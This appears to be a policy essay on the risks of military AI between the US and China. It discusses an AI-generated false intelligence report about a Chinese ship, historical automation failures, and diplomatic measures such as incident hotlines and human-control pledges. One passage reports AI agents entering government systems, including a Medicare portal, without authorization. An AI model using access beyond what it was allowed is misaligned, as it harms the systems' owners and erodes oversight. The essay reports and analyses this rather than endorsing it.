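The ship case is a simple example of a risk externality, because Special Operations Command decided how carefully to check its reports, while a Chinese crew would have borne much of the risk. China did not need any military AI of its own to be in danger. This is the kind of accident Danzig warned about, but it involved only one side's software, so it is not evidence about how two rivals' systems would interact.

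People stopped the operation, but people had also passed the report along. Danzig doubted that a human in the loop could independently check a machine. The officials in 2026 did so because they examined the basis for the report.

That kind of check doesn't always happen, and it helps only if commanders act on the result. The senators also asked about an American strike in February on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 children and adults. They cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an account of the senators' letter by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites an earlier CNN story that American commanders had ignored a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date. If both accounts are right, either better software or acting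 on the warning might have helped at Minab.

There is some evidence that haste contributed to the ship incident. Intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that the government has no single standard for verifying AI output, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Researchers have found similar over-reliance on automated advice in surveys. But nobody has reported that this analyst was in a hurry, or that Hegseth's January order to speed up the use of AI influenced the analyst.

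If American forces had boarded the ship, the United States would have had to convince China that a chatbot's mistake was the reason, and Chinese officials might have suspected that the mistake was an excuse to search the ship. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts calling for cooperation on AI safety. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, said AI's advantages create risks when speed comes before verification. The analysts' calls fit with proposals for a hotline about AI incidents, but they were reacting to a cancelled operation, and a boarding would probably have drawn a harsher response.

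### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and relations with the United States were very bad.

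Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that an American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radars, which could confirm a launch only some minutes later, never picked anything up. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile engine flames.

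Petrov could not have launched Soviet missiles himself. His superiors would have had to accept the warning, and the country's leaders would have had to order an attack before radar could show whether the warning was false. Saying that he alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore an exaggeration. Still, a fault in a Soviet warning system had put American cities at some risk, and American leaders could do nothing about it because they did not know about it.

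Petrov relied on his expectation that a real attack would probably involve many more than five missiles, which was not built into the warning system. This would not have helped if sunlight on the clouds had made the system report 500. The system did not use machine learning, but a modern one that does could fail in a similar way if its training data left out an unusual pattern of sunlight.

Petrov had much less time than the officials who checked the report on the Chinese ship. Those officials could cancel a boarding without endangering their country, but a Soviet officer who wrongly dismissed a real attack might have left his country unable to retaliate from its missile silos.

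### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The jet's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet once its flight path changed.

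Ten days later, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriots operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their operators to trust the software.

Unlike the other cases, the Patriot shootdowns provide enough information to estimate an error rate, though the rate depends on what one counts. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition missions, or about one for every 20,000 flown. The army also credited them with intercepting nine Iraqi missiles, so by that count two of the 11 targets they hit, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. A system can therefore misjudge very few of the aircraft that fly past and still be wrong many of the times it fires.

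Both countries accepted that the shootdowns were accidents. Britain was an ally, had its own officers in the campaign, and could investigate with American help. If the Tornado had belonged to a rival, its government would have had only an American explanation for the crew's deaths. Lin-Greenberg's wargame suggests that those deaths would have made restraint much harder.

### The stock-market crash of 2010

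The Patriot crews dealt with one system's errors, but the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 involved many separate programs. The programs drove American stocks down about 9% from the previous day's close, and the market recovered most of the loss within minutes. US regulators took almost five months to reconstruct what had happened.

Investigators found that a large investment fund had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the market. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought some of the contracts and began selling them back and forth to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This reselling increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

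Each program followed a rule that made some sense on its own. If ten buyers pass the same contract along, the recorded volume rises tenfold, even though no more people want to keep it. The danger came from combining a rule that treated volume as a sign of demand with other rules that created volume without demand. This did not require a programming error at either firm, and testing one program alone might not have revealed the problem. Other researchers have disputed how important the fund's sale was, and prosecutors later charged a trader in London with helping to cause the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

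The crash shows how the "flash war" that Scharre described could begin, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is. Armed drones, unlike trading programs, run out of ammunition. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The stock exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades, but militaries could not undo the sinking of a ship. The regulators also had every firm's trading records, whereas two hostile governments would be unlikely to share their weapons' records, so each might have to guess whose program had started the shooting.

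### AI agents in government systems

In cyber operations, finding out who acted is even harder. In 2026, AI agents run by the American company OpenAI entered government systems without authorization, including a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) compares the recent break-ins by AI companies' software during testing to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. A government that finds such an intruder may be able to trace it to an American company, but still not know whether the company made a mistake, a criminal misused its software, or American spies were behind it. Prompt notice from the company or its government could help settle this. In the Australian case, notice came late. An ally can treat such a delay as carelessness, but a rival that had already begun to investigate might take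 it as evidence of a cover-up.

### What a few cases can establish

A single case can show that a kind of failure is possible. The Patriot shootdowns show that trained crews will sometimes fire on friendly aircraft because software has misidentified them. If CNN's sources are right, a chatbot's error can put aircraft in the air before anyone checks it. The ship case is weaker evidence than the Patriot cases because investigators have published nothing about it.

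Public cases are a poor guide to how often these errors happen, because we don't know what share of them become public. If each serious AI error in military intelligence had a 50% chance of becoming public, one public case would suggest about two errors in total, but if the chance were 2%, it would suggest about 50. The single source who told CNN that AI hallucinations had occurred elsewhere did not say how many or whether any had led forces to move.

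Secrecy also affects which cases people hear about. Armed forces have good reasons to hide near misses, which can embarrass them and reveal weaknesses to an enemy. The 1983 alarm became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. American cases may come out sooner because journalists can find officials willing to talk, so a list of known cases could make American systems look more dangerous than Chinese or Russian ones even if the American ones are safer. Journalists are also more likely to report an error that nearly led to a clash with China than one that only wasted an analyst's time. The public record could therefore undercount errors and make the typical one look worse than it is.

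Judging whether AI has increased the danger also requires knowing how often analysts go wrong without it. Suppose that analysts working alone write 10,000 reports a year and 50 of them, or 0.5%, contain a serious error. With AI they write 100,000, and only 0.1% contain one. Each report is now one-fifth as likely to be badly wrong, but the number of bad reports doubles to 100 a year, and officials have ten times as many reports to check. More false alarms could therefore reach commanders even if AI made analysts more accurate.

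The senators' request could produce some of these missing numbers. According to Report, they want inspectors general to have unrestricted access to any other cases the government has not disclosed. Investigators could then count the errors, compare them with the total number of reports written with and without AI, and find out how far each error travelled before someone caught it.

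## Agreements and communication channels between rivals

If the planned boarding of the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 had led to a clash, the US government would have needed a quick way to explain the mistake to the Chinese government. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents.

Diplomacy also provides evidence about which game the rivals are playing. If leaders prefer mutual restraint, as in the Stag Hunt, they should accept limits that require them to give something up, provided they trust the other side to do the same. Signing a statement that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of that preference, because leaders in a Prisoner's Dilemma would sign it too.

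### Human control of nuclear weapons

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that American envoys complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while Chinese envoys complained about American restrictions. The delegations were also mismatched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials.

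Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The NPR report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (KIOS, 2024) notes that China had never made this statement before.

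The statement isn't binding, and neither government gave the other a way to check it. Neither had to give up much to make it, since the United States had published a similar policy in 2022 and there is no public sign that China wanted a machine to launch its missiles. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, though they have not made formal commitments.

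The statement addresses only one of the four channels of danger, shorter decision time, and only its last step. It keeps the leaders' decision with people, but each side can still automate the warning and assessment that come before it. Both countries could honor the statement, and a president could still have only one minute to respond to an automated system's mistake.

### A channel for AI incidents

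The governments then held no official talks on AI for two years. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Before meeting Xi that week, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

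After the meeting, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also announced both in *Urgent* (2026).

The accounts differed mainly over the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept writing "AI". The disagreement is minor, but it suggests that the two governments may describe the same conversation differently even when neither has much to gain from doing so.

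The announcement left out most of what the channel would need to work. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, it gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would share. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing. He also said he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

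A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more precise. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems. An officer could tell from the text whether an event had to be reported. With the new channel, an officer whose patrol boat has fired by mistake would first have to find out whether that counts as an AI incident.

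The officer might also have to find the right person to tell. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's Commerce Ministry as saying that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trade officials would probably not be the first to hear that a navy had lost control of a boat.

The channel could reduce the danger that a rival misreads an accident, but only if the rival believes the message. Suppose nine in ten such incidents are accidents and the rest are deliberate attacks. If state A would call every incident an accident, state B learns nothing from A's message and should still put the chance of an attack at 10%. Now suppose A also recalls its other boats and hands over the records of the one that fired. If A would do this after every accident but after only one deliberate attack in ten, B can lower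 its estimate to about 1%. Agreeing in advance on what a government will do after an accident is therefore as important as setting up the channel.

### The understanding at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

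The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The only public evidence that Xi accepted a military rule is therefore an American official's televised statement.

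Bessent also described the rule in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and later as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to approve each shot by a patrol boat. Under the second, a person could order the patrol and the boat could then fire without further approval, because a single shot is not a major operation, even though it might start one.

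Even the stricter version might not have prevented the trouble over the Chinese ship, since people had approved the plan to board it. Requiring a person's involvement does not ensure that the person has time to disagree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must be made by people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

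Both leaders remain free to compete. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States must stay ahead in AI. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

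### Talks at the United Nations

The United Nations talks involve more countries and could produce a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes how the December 2021 review conference sent the subject back to a group of experts after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits.

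Before the review conference in November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference ended on 21 November without settling that question. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members gave the experts two years to "develop" an instrument instead, as explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts can recommend that it become a binding protocol.

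At UN talks on autonomous weapons, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule, and the talks ended without a binding agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

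Countries that want to ban autonomous weapons could write their own treaty without the objectors, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out the rivalries that matter most for strategic stability.

The UN talks are also mainly about protecting civilians. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could reduce accidents between rival systems. But a weapon that attacks only missile launchers might remain legal, and software that finds those launchers for a human commander isn't an autonomous weapon.

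| Measure | Is it binding? | How could a rival check it? | Danger it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | No | Barely, because launch procedures are secret | Shorter decision time, at the last step |
| Incident channel, 2026 | No | By sending a message and seeing who answers | Accidents that look like attacks |
| Exchange of testing practices, 2026 | No | By comparing published standards, but not secret test results | Pressure to cut testing |
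| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | No, and no text is public | Not until both sides define human involvement | Shorter decision time and some accidents |
| UN talks | The members have not decided | The members have not decided | Accidents, if rules cover unpredictable weapons |

None of these measures would make B's missile trucks harder to find. Chinese specialists on nuclear forces worry most about a rival finding such trucks, and a state would have to give up a real military advantage to reduce that danger. The agreements so far are good evidence that both governments want to avoid an accidental war, but weak evidence that either would accept a limit that took away such an advantage.

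### Proposals for firmer rules

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought American and Chinese experts together for unofficial talks on AI and security. The Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes proposals that two participants published in September 2026.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only people be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

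Sisson's rule would reduce accidents, but it would still allow people to choose to attack nuclear command themselves, as players did in Schneider's wargames. A ban on all such attacks would address this larger danger, but it would require states to give up a weapon that the players trusted and wanted to use.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that the United States and China agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Suppose an American officer approves a list of 200 targets in the morning and drones attack them during the day, while a Chinese officer approves each strike separately. Each government could call its own practice human control and accuse the other of cheating. The Brookings-Tsinghua group has tried to reduce such confusion by having each side's experts write their own list of definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives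 the American definitions.

Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, one country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. A hotline would let the first government say that the action was an accident or that it was still investigating. But Jiang warns that automated exchanges in cyberspace may be too fast for people to interrupt, in which case a call could affect only what leaders do next. To stop the exchange, each side would have to limit what its software may do without permission. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

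In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement should be judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps meant to make rivals less opaque to each other and to lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel would not slow either country's progress or change the balance between them, and that they come with no enforcement or verification.

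A measure can be worth having even if both sides go on building weapons. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to meet every year to discuss incidents. The agreement didn't reduce either fleet. Captains could see for themselves whether the other side was keeping to it.

Perry World House began a project in November 2026 to find similar measures for issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons. Its researchers doubt that Cold War treaties can work among three major nuclear powers, but they think concern about AI may make cooperation easier than it is on nuclear weapons alone. They argue that agreements need to keep pace only with how fast armed forces absorb AI, which takes years, so they reject the common objection that the technology changes too fast. Hegseth's order to deliver new models within 30 days of release will test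 that claim, though armed forces can receive a model long before they change how they plan and train.

### The verification problem

Traditional inspections work because cheating takes time and leaves evidence. Suppose state A has promised that a person will approve every shot its 200 patrol boats fire, but 20 of the boats can fire without approval. If state B's inspectors examine 20 boats chosen at random and can recognise the forbidden software, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one violation.

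Now suppose all 200 boats comply on the day of the visit, but A can send them new software overnight. The inspectors will find no violations even if they examine every boat. B could return more often, but A needs only an hour between visits to change the software. The 1972 limits on missile defences didn't have this problem, because neither side could build a large radar overnight.

Allowing inspection can also harm A, because B's engineers may learn how to fool A's software. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Perry World House cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to catch cheating can also expose a state's weaknesses.

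Suppose a limit on autonomous boats would be worth 3 to state A if state B kept to it. Thorough inspections would reveal A's weaknesses, a loss of 5, so A refuses them. Lighter inspections would mean a loss of only 1, but B could then cheat so easily that the limit would be worth just 0.5, so A refuses these too. If the same values apply to B, the two states will sign nothing, even though both would like the limit.

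Cryptography offers a partial solution. A could give B a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software but doesn't reveal how it works. After an accident, A could show the software to a neutral investigator, who would check it against the fingerprint. This would prove that A had not written the software after the accident as an excuse. It wouldn't prove that the boat was running that software, or stop A from installing different software later.

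Rivals can more easily verify an agreement that limits what machines do instead of what software they run. If two navies agreed to keep uncrewed boats at least five kilometres from each other's ships, any captain with radar could check compliance. If a software update made a boat break the rule, the other side would see it as soon as the boat came too close. Radar wouldn't show whether a person was controlling the boat, but the distance would give people more time to react if nobody was.

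### Unanswered calls and unequal limits

Sceptics can point to February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Such a delay would make the channel useless in a crisis where leaders have only minutes.

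A channel for reporting accidents could make things worse, because each state may draw conclusions from the other's silence. If state A's boat fires by accident and its officers are still waiting for permission to report it, state B may reasonably conclude that the shot was deliberate.

Sceptics also argue that limits favour the side more willing to cheat. If A keeps a person in control of every shot and B secretly does not, A's boats will be slower in a fight. Since neither can check the other's software, the state that keeps its promise takes most of the risk. This is a strong argument against unverified limits on useful weapons. American officials who think that whoever wins the AI race wins everything will find it especially convincing.

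This objection is much weaker against notification, because a warning can help the state that sends it. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet leaders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war. He had good reason to send that message even if the Soviet Union wouldn't have done the same.

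Testing standards fall in between. A state has its own reasons to test, but they may not be enough when the likely victims are foreign, as in the game with the two patrol boats. Shared standards help most when each side would test if it expected the other to. Perry World House notes that companies developed much of this technology, so some testing standards are already public. Governments could cite them in an agreement without revealing a classified program.

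Regular practice could make unanswered calls less likely. During the Cold War, operators in Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour. Chinese and American officers could do the same, and their leaders could authorise them in advance to reply briefly that they had received a warning and were looking into it. That reply would commit neither government to anything, so an officer could send it without waiting days for approval.
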